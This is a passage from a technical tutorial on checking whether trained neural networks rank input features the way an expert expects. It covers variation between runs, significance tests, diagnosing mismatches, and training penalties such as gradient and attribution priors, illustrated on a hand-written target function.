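Other scores have different chance levels. In a region with two used inputs out of five, a random order averages a precision-recall area of 0.59, so the 0.50 in the table above is worse than guessing. Requiring the exact order of the used inputs is stricter, because a random order puts X1 first and X2 second one time in 20. Two independent random orders would be right in both regions one time in 400.

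### Variation between training runs

Training starts from random weights and uses a random sample of cases, so two networks trained in the same way can rank the inputs differently. For one of the neural networks that Balfaqih and Arief retrained, the top five features from different runs had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.38, so two runs typically shared two or three of their top five. Other networks rank features more consistently. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) reports an average Spearman coefficient of 0.91 between runs of a neural network on elite football data, and 0.99 for a random forest.

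Some of this variation comes from the cases used for measurement. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports on 50 models trained on the same data with different random seeds. The order of 23% of feature pairs was unstable when the test set was fixed, and 37% when it also changed between runs. A tester with a hand-written function can separate the effect of the test cases from that of the seed by measuring every network on the same large set of fresh cases.

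How often two inputs change places depends on the gap between their average scores and on how much the scores vary. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) proves a simple bound for independent scores. If inputs i and j have average scores μ_i > μ_j and variances σ_i² and σ_j² across runs, then i outranks j with a probability of at least

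1 − (σ_i² + σ_j²)/(μ_i − μ_j)²

Suppose every score in the working function has a standard deviation of 0.1 across runs. By mean absolute gradient, X3 leads X1 by 0.5, so the order is right in at least 92% of runs. By total effect, X6 leads X1 by only 0.042, which is too little for the bound to guarantee the order. If the scores are normally distributed, X6 ranks higher in about 62% of runs. A pass mark that depends on their order would reject many good networks, so the designer should widen the gap or count the pair as tied.

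Jenul and colleagues trained 30 networks for each target function, starting from different weights. They dropped outliers and networks that explained less than 80% of the variance, then averaged Spearman's coefficient over the remaining 18 to 20 runs per function. This is reasonable for testing an importance method, since a network that has not learned the function cannot be expected to show the function's feature ranking. A test of the training itself should report the 10 to 12 excluded runs as part of the result.

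Averaging over runs gives steadier scores but doesn't correct a mistake that all the networks share. Twenty networks that all miss the switch will produce a stable but wrong ranking. Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* that, for importance measures based on differences in loss, the models' prediction error is usually the main source of error in the scores, and that averaging the scores of separate models doesn't remove it. Averaging the models' predictions first, and then scoring the combined model, reduces this error. But the combined model is a different model, so the tester should score it only if it is the one people will use.

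Methods that use random sampling also need enough samples to rank one network's inputs reliably. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) describes procedures that keep sampling until the top K inputs are correct with a chosen probability. One of them, StableSHAP, concentrates its samples on inputs whose ranks are high and uncertain. In one example, the top input, marital status, needed only the initial 100 samples because it led by a wide margin. These guarantees apply to a single trained network, so the tester still needs repeated training runs.

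### Testing whether an input matters at all

A ranking orders the inputs but doesn't show whether each one matters. *AICO* (Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn, 2026) provides a test of whether an input contributes to a network's predictions. For each test case, the method replaces the input with a neutral value, such as its average in the training data, and records how much the loss rises. If the input is useless, the loss should rise in no more than about half the cases. The test counts the rises and calculates how likely such a count would be by chance, as with coin tosses. The median rise is the importance score and comes with a confidence interval.

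The test used a function of 19 inputs, 12 of which affect the label through straight lines, curves and products. A network trained on a million cases explained more than 99% of the variance. In ten repetitions with 500,000 test cases each, the method detected all 12 used inputs every time and none of the seven unused ones. With only 500 test cases, it still found all 12 but also falsely detected a few unused inputs.

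The confidence intervals show which differences in rank are meaningful. The label contains the term 2·X4·X5, so those two inputs are equally important. Their 99% intervals were almost identical, at about 0.41 to 0.42, and they were the only inputs that swapped ranks between runs.

A ranking that is stable across runs still depends on how the method defines importance. The method ranked X9 first in every run, while most other methods ranked it sixth or seventh. X9 is a yes-or-no input with a coefficient of 5, and the method replaces it with its opposite. This changes the prediction by 5 and raises the squared error by about 25 in a typical case. Using the average as the neutral value lowered X9's score.

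The median causes a problem for functions with regions. In the working function, replacing X1 with zero raises a perfect network's loss only where X6 is low, which is a quarter of the cases. The median rise is therefore zero, although X1 has the second-highest total effect. With a nearly perfect network, tiny errors in the other three quarters would determine whether the test detected X1. Where X6 is low, the median rise is 4 for X1 and 0.25 for X2, so the test would easily detect both.

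Giesecke and colleagues show the value of such subsets on real credit-card data. Education had no significant effect on predictions of default across all 7,500 test customers (p ≈ 0.85), but the p-value was about 0.012 among the 4,029 who were single.

Like permutation importance, the test can miss an input that the network uses wrongly, unless the tester measures the loss against the network's own predictions. With that loss, any reliance on an input raises the loss, so the tester should require the median rise to exceed a minimum size, which the method allows.

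### Setting the pass mark in advance

No single coefficient works as a pass mark for every function, because the highest possible score and the chance level both depend on the number of inputs and ties. It is usually clearer to state what the network must get right. For the working function, with effective weights as the measure, a tester could write down these requirements before training:

1. On fresh cases, the network explains at least 95% of the variance in each region.
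2. Where X6 is low, X1 has a larger average absolute weight than X2, both are above 0.2, and X3, X4 and X5 are each below 0.2.
3. Elsewhere, X3 has a larger average absolute weight than X4, both are above 0.2, and X1, X2 and X5 are each below 0.2.
4. The average signed weights of the used inputs are positive in their own regions.
5. The network's total effect for X6 is within 10% of the true value, 1.375.
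6. At least 19 of 20 training runs meet all these conditions.

The figures of 95%, 0.2 and 10% are judgements, and the expert should help set them. If an expert considers any use of X3 in the low region dangerous, a limit of 0.2 is too high. The number of runs is easier to justify. A training procedure that succeeds in 99% of runs would pass this test about 98% of the time, while one that succeeds in 80% of runs would pass only about 7% of the time.

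Before training, the tester should try the requirements on formulas whose results are known. The target function, with its jump blended over a narrow band, must pass, and the formula without regions must fail. That formula does fail, because it gives X3 a weight of 1.5 where X6 is low. If a formula that the expert would reject passes, the tester can tighten the requirements before the network's results can influence the decision.

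## Finding the cause of a mismatch

A network's measured ranking can differ from the expected one for five reasons, only two of which are faults of the network. Retraining cannot fix the other three, so the tester should find the cause before changing anything.

| Cause | Where the fault lies | Check that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| The network has not fitted one of the regions | network | error on fresh cases, region by region |
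| The network fits, but uses other inputs that carry the same information | network | error after breaking the correlations between inputs |
| The attribution method returns wrong scores | measurement | the same method applied to the target function |
| The two rankings define importance differently | comparison | exact calculation of the quantity the method estimates |
| The target function does not express the expert prior | target function | comparison of the true ranking with the prior |

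The checks that need no network take the least work, so the tester does them first, comparing the prior with the true ranking and then applying the attribution method to the target function. Next, the tester measures the network's error in each region, breaks the correlations between features and measures the error again, and finally trains the network from several random starts. Several causes can act at once, so the tester should score the agreement again after correcting each one.

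### Checking the prior and the method

If the measured ranking matches the true ranking but not the expert's, the network has learned the target function and the error is in the function. Step 3 of the test should catch this before training, but a function can have the right ranking and still be wrong, so the designer can also show the expert some labelled cases. In the working function, when X6 is −0.8, raising X1 by 0.1 raises the label by 0.4, while raising X3 does not change it. If either effect seems odd to the expert, the function contains an error.

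The calculation of the true scores can also contain mistakes. In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025) tested attribution methods on 24 synthetic datasets with two inputs, flipping 0%, 25% or 50% of the labels. When there is noise, their formula, as printed, multiplies each input's true importance by the share of flipped labels. Importance therefore doubles as that share rises from 25% to 50%, even though at 50% the labels are pure noise and neither input can predict them. Both inputs get the same factor, so comparing only their ranks would not reveal the error.

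On real data, it can be impossible to tell whether the expectation or the network is wrong. In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) trained a network on data from a credit-scoring challenge, which encouraged entrants to make their predictions rise or fall steadily with 16 of the features. The network did so for 15, but its predictions rose with the time since a customer last opened an account, where the challenge expected a fall. Four attribution methods showed this rise. When the researchers varied the feature across a range of values in every case, the predictions rose in 70% of cases. This rules out the attribution methods as the cause of the mismatch, but not a mistaken expectation. With a hand-written target function, the tester can check the expectation against the formula.

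Applying the attribution method to the target function tests both the method and its definition of importance. If the method returns the true ranking, both are sound. If not, the tester should compute the exact value of what the method is meant to estimate and compare it with the method's scores. For example, permutation importance disagrees with the mean absolute gradient on the working function. Its scores should be twice the total effects. If they are, the method is working and the mismatch comes from the different definitions of importance. Otherwise, the method is at fault.

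Differences in definition are easy to miss because they can lie in a method's settings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces the disagreements between methods that split one prediction among the inputs to five choices:

- what it means for a feature to be present
- the reference case
- the path from the reference to the case under study
- how the method generates altered cases
- the rule for passing credit back through a network

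The survey proposes that studies report all five. A tester can use the same list to compare the two sides of a mismatch.

A well-known test function shows how much the definition can matter. Its inputs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and five more inputs have no effect:

Y = 10·sin(π·X1·X2) + 20·(X3 − 0.5)² + 10·X4 + 5·X5 + noise

D'Agostino, Ilievski and Shoemaker (2023), in *Learning Active Subspaces and Discovering Important Features*, used this target function to test a radial-basis network, whose units are bell-shaped functions instead of ReLUs. With 500 and 1,000 training cases, the network ranked the useful inputs differently from the other models. This doesn't necessarily mean that any of the models learned the wrong thing, because the ranking depends on how importance is defined. By mean absolute gradient, X1 to X4 tie at exactly 10. By total effect, X4 leads with 8.3,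 followed by X1 and X2 at 6.5 and X3 at 2.2. The network's importance scores used a third definition, based on the shape of its bell curves.

Methods that read a network's weights cannot run on a formula, but the tester can write the working function as a network. Let u = 4·X1 + X2, v = 2·X3 + X4 and

s = 50·ReLU(X6 + 0.51) − 50·ReLU(X6 + 0.49)

so that s is 0 when X6 is below −0.51 and 1 when it is above −0.49. The output is

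ReLU(u − 5s) − ReLU(−u − 5s) + ReLU(v − 3(1 − s)) − ReLU(−v − 3(1 − s))

When s is 0, the first two terms give u, and the last two are 0 because v always lies between −3 and 3. When s is 1, the first two are 0 and the last two give v. The first layer can pass an input on unchanged as ReLU(X1) − ReLU(−X1). Outside a band that holds 1% of cases, the network exactly equals the working function, so any wrong ranking inside a region comes from the method or its definition.

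In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) set the weights of much larger networks by hand. One has 17 layers and 675,033 weights, and identifies the most common colour among the patches in an image. They point out that a method that fails on such a network is unreliable, but one that passes may still fail on a trained network.

### Measuring the error in each region

Suppose the designer moves the boundary of the working function to −0.96, so that the low region holds 2% of cases. The label's variance is then 0.02 × 17/3 + 0.98 × 5/3 = 1.747. A network that outputs zero in the low region and is perfect elsewhere has a mean squared error of 0.02 × 17/3 = 0.113, so it explains 93.5% of the variance despite learning nothing about the low region.

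The overall ranking hardly shows the fault either. The true scores of X1 to X5, measured by mean absolute gradient, are 0.08, 0.02, 1.96, 0.98 and 0, and the network's are 0, 0, 1.96, 0.98 and 0. The Spearman coefficient between the two sets is 0.89, but the network explains none of the variance within the low region.

A fresh sample of 1,000 cases would contain only about 20 with X6 between −1 and −0.96, too few for a precise estimate. The tester can instead draw 1,000 cases from that range, because the known function can label as many as needed. If the labels contain noise, the tester should subtract the noise variance from the error before judging the network. In one of Katakam's synthetic tasks, the network classified 92.1% of test cases correctly, but the labels included random noise, so some of the remaining errors were unavoidable.

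Comparing the error on fresh cases with the error on the training cases shows whether the network memorised the training cases or learned almost nothing. D'Agostino and colleagues' results include both failures. In one problem, four of ten inputs determined which of two classes a case belonged to. After training on 100 cases, the radial-basis network classified all of them correctly but only 65% of fresh ones, so it had memorised the training cases. In another problem, three of ten inputs determined which of four classes a case belonged to. After training on 100 cases, the network classified 24% of them and 31% of fresh ones correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so it had learned almost nothing. Its importance ranking was poor in both problems.

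More data improved the accuracy and the rankings together:

| Training cases | Two-class problem, fresh cases right | Four-class problem, fresh cases right | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 31% | poor in both |
| 500 | 90% | 51% | much better in both |
| 1,000 | 93% | 55% | much better in both |

A model's accuracy and the quality of its importance ranking are not strictly linked. On the test function with the sine term, all the models for which D'Agostino and colleagues report results picked out the five useful inputs with only 100 cases, though the radial-basis network's error later fell by more than half. On the two-class problem with 500 cases, a competing network was slightly more accurate than the radial-basis network (90.5% against 89.8%) but hardly separated the useful inputs from the rest. High accuracy with a bad ranking suggests, but does not prove, that the fault may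 lie in how importance is measured.

The size of the network matters as well as the amount of data. Tan and colleagues trained two networks on 50,000 samples from a sum of curves, which used eight inputs and ignored two more. The smaller network, described at the start, had one layer of eight units and an error of 0.48. The larger had two layers of 512 units and an error of 0.14. The label's variance, calculated from the formula, is about 5.7, so even the small network explained about 96% of it, although its curves were inaccurate. The large network explained more than 99%, and its curves were wrong mainly where the true ones turned sharply.

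Tan and colleagues could attribute the mismatch to the network because they also measured the error of their explanations. Each explanation was a simple model trained to imitate a network. The one for the small network reproduced its predictions to within 0.14, so most of the gap between the explanation's curves and the true function came from the network. When they added interactions to the function, the explanations became the larger source of error. The large network's error was 0.21, but the explanations, which could not represent interactions, missed its predictions by 0.35.

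They then used the curves to predict where the networks would fail. On cases chosen because the small network's curves matched the truth, its error fell from 0.48 to 0.42. On cases chosen because the large network's curves did not match, its error rose from 0.14 to 0.17. Both changes are small but in the expected direction. A tester can use the same idea to look for badly fitted areas inside a region.

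A feature ranking is not worth interpreting if the model predicts little better than chance. In one of Ayad and colleagues' datasets, half the labels had been flipped, so there was nothing to learn. A decision tree with 58% accuracy gave all the importance to the second input, although the original labels had depended only on the first.

Monke and colleagues suggest another way to find badly trained areas. Their decision tree records how many cases fall into each activation region of a ReLU network, and they propose treating regions with few cases as possibly undertrained. They report no experiment that tests this. The count could also miss the failure in the example above. A network that used 2·X3 + X4 everywhere might have a single activation region containing every case, so no region would be flagged. Counting the cases in each combination of activation region and target region would be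 more useful. If cases from both sides of the boundary share an activation region, the network is applying one formula to both.

The tree can directly reveal a complete failure. Monke and colleagues found that some of their networks had become linear, applying one formula to all cases. Such a network cannot have learned the working function, whatever its overall ranking.

### What accuracy can prove

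Low error in every region shows that the network has learned to predict the labels, but it doesn't necessarily show which inputs the network uses. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) showed when accuracy does reveal that a network uses a particular feature. They took photographs of two similar bird species, kept each label with probability r and flipped it otherwise. They then added a visible change, such as a watermark, to the images with one of the new labels. A network that ignores the change has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r), so higher accuracy proves that it uses the change.

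Luck can still raise the score on a small test set. If r is 0.7, a network that ignores the watermark has about a one in a thousand chance of getting at least 160 of 200 test images right. The proof also covers only whether the change is present or absent. A network may recognise one class because an expected watermark is missing, so Zhou and colleagues count any place as important if a watermark could appear there.

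Researchers trained 100 networks with r = 0.5, so that only the change added to the images was useful for predicting the label, and 70 of the networks reached a test accuracy above 95%. None of the five attribution methods consistently gave the changed area all the credit. The best method, based on Shapley values, gave it 69% on average when it covered 40% of the image. These networks could not have reached that accuracy without relying on the change, so the shortfall was an error in the attribution methods.

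The same reasoning works for the working function. A model without input i must leave at least that input's total effect unexplained, so the share of the variance it can explain is at most

1 − T_i / Var(Y)

| Missing input | All cases | X6 below −0.5 | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 50.0% | 5.9% | 100% |
| X2 | 96.9% | 94.1% | 100% |
| X3 | 62.5% | 100% | 20.0% |
| X4 | 90.6% | 100% | 80.0% |
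| X6 | 48.4% | – | – |

The pass mark of 95% in each region is therefore just high enough to ensure that a passing network uses both active inputs there, but the network may use other inputs too. If it computes 4·X1 + X2 + b·X3 in the low region, the extra term adds b²/3 to its error, and b could be as large as 0.92 before the network failed. To rule out a weight above 0.2 by accuracy alone, the tester would have to require the network to explain about 99.8% of the variance, so the tester still has to read the weights.

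Researchers often skip this step and assume that an accurate network uses the designed features. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) tests image attribution methods on circles, squares and triangles placed over busy backgrounds. The backgrounds do not help identify the shape, so the paper assumes that the network's decision depends on the whole shape. Ruling out the background is reasonable, but Zhang and colleagues object to assuming that the network uses the whole shape, because it might recognise a square from its corners alone.

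### Inputs that carry the same information

Accuracy proves nothing about an input that has an exact copy. If X5 always equals X1, the total effect of X1 is zero and the limit in the formula above rises to 100%. In the low region, a network can compute

(4 − w)·X1 + w·X5 + X2

for any value of w and always make the same predictions. There are infinitely many such networks, with very different rankings. To tell them apart, the tester draws new values of X5 independently of X1 and measures the error again. The network's predictions are then off by w·(X5 − X1) in the low region, and its explained variance over all cases falls to 1 − w²/16.

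| Weight on X1 | Weight on X5 | Mean absolute gradient of X1 | Mean absolute gradient of X5 | Variance explained with the copy | Variance explained with fresh X5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 100% | 94% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% | 75% |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 100% | 0% |
| 8 | −4 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 0% |

In the last row, X1 even scores higher than X3, which scores 1.5. The expert would accept only the first row, but the training data gives no reason to prefer it.

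A feature that nearly copies another causes almost the same problem. Suppose X5 equals X1 plus an error with a standard deviation of 0.05. A network that uses X5 instead of X1 still explains 99.3% of the variance in the low region, well above a 95% threshold.

The type of model can affect how importance is divided between inputs. In one of Ayad and colleagues' datasets, the label depended on the first input, and the second was perfectly correlated with it. A decision tree gave the first input all the importance, while a random forest split it 0.49 to 0.51. Both models were 100% accurate. Ayad and colleagues count both inputs as fully important here, on the grounds that the second has an indirect influence, so by their definition the forest is right and the tree is wrong. A tester who counts only the inputs in the formula would conclude the opposite.

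Zhang and colleagues showed that a neural network can ignore a designed feature. They trained a network on just two images, one for each class. Each image had a large object in the centre and a smaller one near the edge, and the designers regarded both as relevant. The network learned to classify both images correctly. When the researchers showed it the objects separately, it classified the edge objects correctly every time but the central ones only half the time, no better than guessing. They concluded that it had completely ignored the centre.

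That conclusion is slightly too strong. With only two images, half is a single image, and the network may have responded to the central objects without changing its decision. It also performed its task correctly, since either object was enough to identify the class. The experiment does show that perfect accuracy on the designed data is not enough to establish which of two equivalent features a network uses.

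Zhou and colleagues got a different result on an earlier benchmark of dogs and birds, in which the background perfectly matched the class. The benchmark's creators had argued that a correct attribution should highlight only the background. But the network that Zhou and colleagues trained on the same data was accurate with the background alone, with the animal alone and with both. When features are redundant, the designer cannot predict whether a network will use one or both, and has to test the network to find out.

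With a hand-written target function, the tester can check whether the network relies on a stand-in, meaning an input that is correlated with the one the function uses. The tester draws every input independently, labels these new cases with the function, and compares the network's error on them with its error on fresh cases that keep the correlations. A much higher error in some region means that the network uses a stand-in there. Redrawing one input at a time then helps to identify it. But if either of two inputs is enough to produce the output, changing only one may have no effect, so the tester should also redraw suspected pairs together. Because the new cases differ from those in training, the size of the rise in error is less reliable than the fact that it occurs.

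Retraining without the suspected input does not show whether the original model relied on it, because retraining, like LOCO, tests a new model. Zhou and colleagues note that the new model may do equally well with a different input, even if the original relied entirely on the removed one.

Even independent inputs can be correlated by chance in a region with few training cases. Among 20 cases, the correlation between two independent inputs is typically about 0.2, positive or negative. In the 2% example, only about 20 of 1,000 training cases would come from the low region, so the network could learn to rely on X3 or X5 there. Testing on new cases also reveals this, because the chance correlation disappears.

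### Training from several random starts

Retraining the network on the same cases, changing only the starting weights, shows whether a fault comes from one unlucky run or from something the runs share. Katakam used four random seeds, but each one produced a new dataset, a new network and a new set of attributions, so the spread in the results combines variation from all three.

Two importance scores that vary from run to run but have a stable sum suggest that the inputs are exact copies of each other. Each unit in the first layer receives X1 and X5 through separate weights. Because the two inputs are always equal, ordinary training changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them stays at its starting value. If the starting weights are small, the two inputs end up with roughly equal importance. The exact split varies from run to run, but in a well-fitted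 network the effective weights of X1 and X5 in the low region always add up to about 4.

The errors in each region help to interpret the other patterns:

| Rankings across runs | Errors on fresh cases | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| all wrong in the same way | low in every region | method, definition, or a stand-in that every run uses |
| different | low in every region | inputs that carry the same information, or true scores too close to separate |
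| wrong only in some runs | high in those runs | training that sometimes fails |
| all wrong in the same region | high in that region | too few cases there, or too small a network |

If every run gives the same wrong ranking with low errors, and the errors stay low after the tester has broken the correlations, the remaining possible causes are the importance method and the definition of importance. A method can be correct on the target function but wrong on the trained network, for example because a few extremely steep slopes dominate an average. In one of Tan and colleagues' networks, trained on real data, 99% of the slopes lay between −5.6 and 6, but 16 had magnitudes above 1,000, and explanations based on average slopes no longer matched the network's predictions. The tester can check for this by changing the suspect input directly in a few hundred cases and recording how the network's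 predictions change.

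## Deciding whether to retrain, and how

The cause of a mismatch determines what the tester should do next, and only some causes call for retraining.

| Cause of the mismatch | Action | Retrain? |
|---|---|---|
| too few training cases in one region | draw more cases there | yes |
| network too small, or training too short | enlarge the network or train for longer | yes |
| reliance on a stand-in | draw the inputs independently, or penalise the stand-in | yes |
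| wrong scores from the attribution method | change the method | no |
| two definitions of importance | recompute one ranking | no |
| target function does not express the prior | correct the function and its labels | yes, as a new test |

More training cases help when the network fits the training cases in a region but not new cases there. If it fits neither, longer training or a larger network is the better choice. Suppose the low region of the working function holds only 2% of cases. Drawing half the training cases from that region gives it 25 times as much weight in the average loss. A small network may then fit the other region worse, so the tester should measure the error in both.

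When the target function is hand-written, the simplest way to stop a network from relying on a stand-in feature is to generate new data. If X5 copies X1, the tester can draw X5 independently in a tenth of the cases and keep the copy in the rest. The best estimate of X1 from X5 is then 0.9·X5, so a network that used X5 instead of X1 could explain at most 0.9², or 81%, of the variance that X1 contributes. It could therefore explain at most about 90.5% of the label's total variance, while a network that used X1 could explain all of it. Penalties are more useful when the tester cannot create such cases, or when the expert knows something that is not in the data.

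### Penalising gradients

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add a term to the loss that penalises a network for responding to inputs that an expert has declared irrelevant. For a classifier, the loss is

L = −Σ_n Σ_k y_nk·log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

Here n is a case, k a class and d an input, and ŷ_nk is the probability the network gives to class k in case n. The first term penalises wrong answers, and the last keeps the weights θ small. In the middle term, A_nd is 1 if the expert considers input d irrelevant in case n, and 0 otherwise. Because A_nd is set for each case, the penalty on an input can apply in one region and not in another.

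Ross and colleagues penalise large gradients for irrelevant inputs instead of demanding large gradients for relevant ones, because a good classifier can have small gradients for relevant inputs far from its decision boundary. With two classes, however, their penalty vanishes on the boundary, where both probabilities are one half, because it uses the gradient of the sum of the two log probabilities, which is zero there. Penalising the gradient of the score that the network computes before converting it to probabilities would avoid this.

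Their first experiment used small colour images that a network could classify by either a rule about the corner pixels or a rule about the top row. Without a penalty, the network learned the corner rule from every random start. Penalising reliance on the corners made it use the top-row rule instead. This required expert masks for about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, but 50 were enough when every training step included some of them. Over a wide range of settings, the network mixed the two rules, so a penalty can reduce reliance on an input without ending it.

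Two further experiments added misleading inputs to real data. The first combined four flower measurements with medical measurements of breast tumours, and either set could predict the label. Average test accuracy was 92%, but it fell to 81% when the researchers removed the flower measurements from the test data. After training with a penalty on those measurements, accuracy was almost the same with and without them. In the second experiment, each image of a handwritten digit had a grey patch in a corner. The patch's shade revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. The network's accuracy was 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. The penalty restored test accuracy to about 96%, the level of a network trained without patches.

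The penalty strength, λ₁, is hard to choose by held-out accuracy if the held-out data contain the same misleading pattern as the training data. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty and the prediction loss are similar in size. They found that changing λ₁ by a factor of ten in either direction made little difference, but a much stronger penalty made the network no more accurate than guessing.

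### Penalising X3 and X4 in the wrong place

Suppose a network trained on the working function relies on X3 and X4 where X6 is low, and the expert says they are irrelevant in that region. If the tester penalises reliance on X3 and X4 everywhere, the penalty also pushes the network away from the correct formula in the other region.

The size of the damage is easy to calculate if the network computes b·X3 + c·X4 throughout that other region. With squared error, the part of the average loss in the region that depends on b is

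(2 − b)²/3 + λb²

This is smallest when b = 2/(1 + 3λ), and the same calculation gives c = 1/(1 + 3λ).

| Penalty strength λ | Weight on X3 | Weight on X4 | Variance explained where X6 is not low | Variance explained overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 95% | 98% |
| 0.3 | 1.05 | 0.53 | 78% | 89% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 44% | 74% |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 6% | 56% |

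The last column assumes the network has learned the low region perfectly. X3 still ranks above X4 in every row, so a rank correlation within the region would not reveal the damage. But at λ = 0.3, X3 falls below X1 in the overall ranking by mean absolute gradient.

If the penalty applies only where X6 is below −0.5, it is zero for the correct network, so λ can be as large as the tester likes. For a network that used 2·X3 + X4 everywhere, the penalty would be 1.25λ. But the penalty doesn't constrain how the network uses X1 and X2, and it is also zero for a network that outputs zero throughout that region. The network therefore still needs enough labelled cases there to learn the right formula.

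The switch variable, X6, is easy to penalise by mistake because it appears in neither formula. A network has to change its output steeply near X6 = −0.5. If it blends the formulas linearly over a band 0.02 wide, the average squared gradient with respect to X6 is about 183. Even with λ = 0.01, total loss is lowest with a band about 0.35 wide, which blends the formulas in 17% of cases.

The tester can catch both mistakes before training by calculating the penalty for the target function, with its jump smoothed over a narrow band. If the result is not close to zero, the penalty conflicts with the labels.

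Penalties can also follow conditional rules in much larger networks. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report training an image classifier to follow rules about when it may rely on a concept, such as the background of a photograph. They penalise reliance on a concept with E[ν(z, v)²], where z is the network's internal state, v is the direction in it that represents the concept, and ν measures how strongly the output responds to that direction. The network may still represent the concept, as long as the concept does not affect the decision. In one test, the background perfectly matched the type of bird in the training photographs, so the network could have predicted the labels equally well from either. With the penalty, accuracy reached its ceiling even for the group of images with the lowest accuracy.

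### Attribution priors

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, generalise the penalty to any differentiable function of the attribution scores:

loss = L(θ; X, y) + λ·Ω(Φ(θ, X))

Φ contains the score of every input in every case, and Ω measures how far the scores depart from the expert's beliefs. Ω can express a ranking of the inputs without target values for their scores. For the low region, a tester could use Ω = max(0, m + φ̄₂ − φ̄₁), where φ̄₁ and φ̄₂ are the average absolute scores of X1 and X2 there. This penalty is zero when φ̄₁ exceeds φ̄₂ by at least m.

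Erion and colleagues argue that plain gradients are poor scores for this purpose because an important input can have a gradient of zero where the network's output is flat. They use expected gradients, which average the following quantity over reference cases x′ from the data and over numbers α between 0 and 1:

(x_i − x′_i) · ∂f/∂x_i, evaluated at x′ + α(x − x′)

The scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. Training needs only one extra gradient calculation per step, because the averaging happens over many steps.

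In one experiment, they trained a network to use gene activity to predict how leukaemia patients' cells would respond to drugs. The penalty was Σ W_ij(φ̄_i − φ̄_j)², where W_ij is larger for genes that biologists consider more closely related. The network predicted significantly better with the penalty than without it. When they replaced the biological links with random ones, the gain disappeared, which suggests that it came from the biological knowledge and not just from an extra penalty. Applying the penalty to plain gradients gave no significant gain either.

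In another experiment, a penalty that concentrated importance on a few inputs improved predictions of ten-year survival when the network was trained on data from only 100 patients. A penalty that smoothed importance scores across neighbouring pixels made an image classifier less sensitive to noise, but cut its accuracy on clean images from 93% to 85%. The researchers had allowed a loss of up to 10% when choosing λ. When they allowed only 1%, the gain in robustness was modest.

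Like local Shapley values, expected gradients can credit inputs that the target function does not use in a region if the reference cases come from the whole dataset. For a perfect network at X6 = −0.75, X3 receives a score of about 1.0 times its value, so penalising that score would push a correct network away from the right answer. The fix is again to draw the reference cases from the same region.

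### CREDO and the expert's curve

An expert who knows the shape of an effect can supply a curve instead of a mask. CREDO, the method of Kancheti and colleagues, compares the slope of that curve with the network's gradient:

R = (1/N) Σ_j max(0, ‖∇f(x_j) ⊙ M − δG_j‖₁ − ε)

M marks the inputs for which the expert has supplied a curve, δG_j contains the slopes of those curves at case j, and ε is a tolerance. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus λR. If the expert's curve is flat, the method penalises the gradient itself, much as Ross and colleagues do. Because the method matches slopes, the expert need not know the curve's height.

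The method distinguishes an input's direct effect from its total causal effect, which also includes its effects through other inputs. This total causal effect is different from the total effect in the sensitivity analysis above. In the body-mass example, owning a dog may lower a person's weight by leading them to walk more, even if it has no direct effect. To control the total causal effect, the tester must know which inputs affect which others, and how.

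On simulated data about grape harvests, where the true effects are known, CREDO reduced the error in the learned direct effect of acidity from 0.600 to 0.064. The learned effect of potassium fell to zero, its true value. Accuracy fell slightly, from 82.95% to 82.60%. On real data, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point for predicting reoffending or cars' fuel economy, and by about three points for house prices. Closer agreement with the expected curves on real data is weak evidence, because CREDO trains the network to match them. Accuracy on noisy inputs is a more independent check. On the fuel-economy data, CREDO raised it from 68% to 80% with heavy noise but lowered it slightly with light noise.

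Kancheti and colleagues show that the average gradient equals the slope of the average direct effect, but their penalty compares the gradient with the slope of the expert's curve in each case. In the working function, the coefficient of X1 is 4 in a quarter of cases and 0 in the rest, so its average slope is 1. If the expert supplies that average, a perfect network gets a penalty of 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5 for X1, while the network without regions, which explains only 48% of the variance, gets none. The tester should instead set the slope for X1 to 4 where X6 is low and to 0 elsewhere.

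### Changing the starting weights or the samples

Al Iqbal put the expert's knowledge into the network before training began. The algorithm, IANN, takes each unit in the first layer, picks some inputs at random, and sets their weights to plus or minus the expert's importance values. The other weights start at random between −0.5 and 0.5. During training, the change in each first-layer weight is multiplied by the importance of its input:

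Δw_ij = α·δ_j·x_i·I_i

In this formula α is the learning rate, δ_j is the error signal at unit j, and I_i is the importance of input i. Weights from important inputs therefore change faster.

Al Iqbal tested IANN on two tasks with DNA sequences, deriving the importance values from existing biological rules. On one task, IANN classified 94.97% of cases correctly, compared with 93.45% for the same network with ordinary training. On the other, the figures were 94.83% and 93.23%. These gains are modest, and the experiments did not test whether the inputs' order of importance in the trained networks matched the expert's.

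Giving an input an importance of zero can work against the expert's intent, because the input's first-layer weights then keep their random starting values throughout training. Later layers must cancel the input's influence, since the first layer cannot remove it. Al Iqbal avoided this problem by giving the least important inputs a value of 0.3. IANN is also a poor remedy for a regional mismatch, because a single importance value per input cannot show that X3 matters in only one region.

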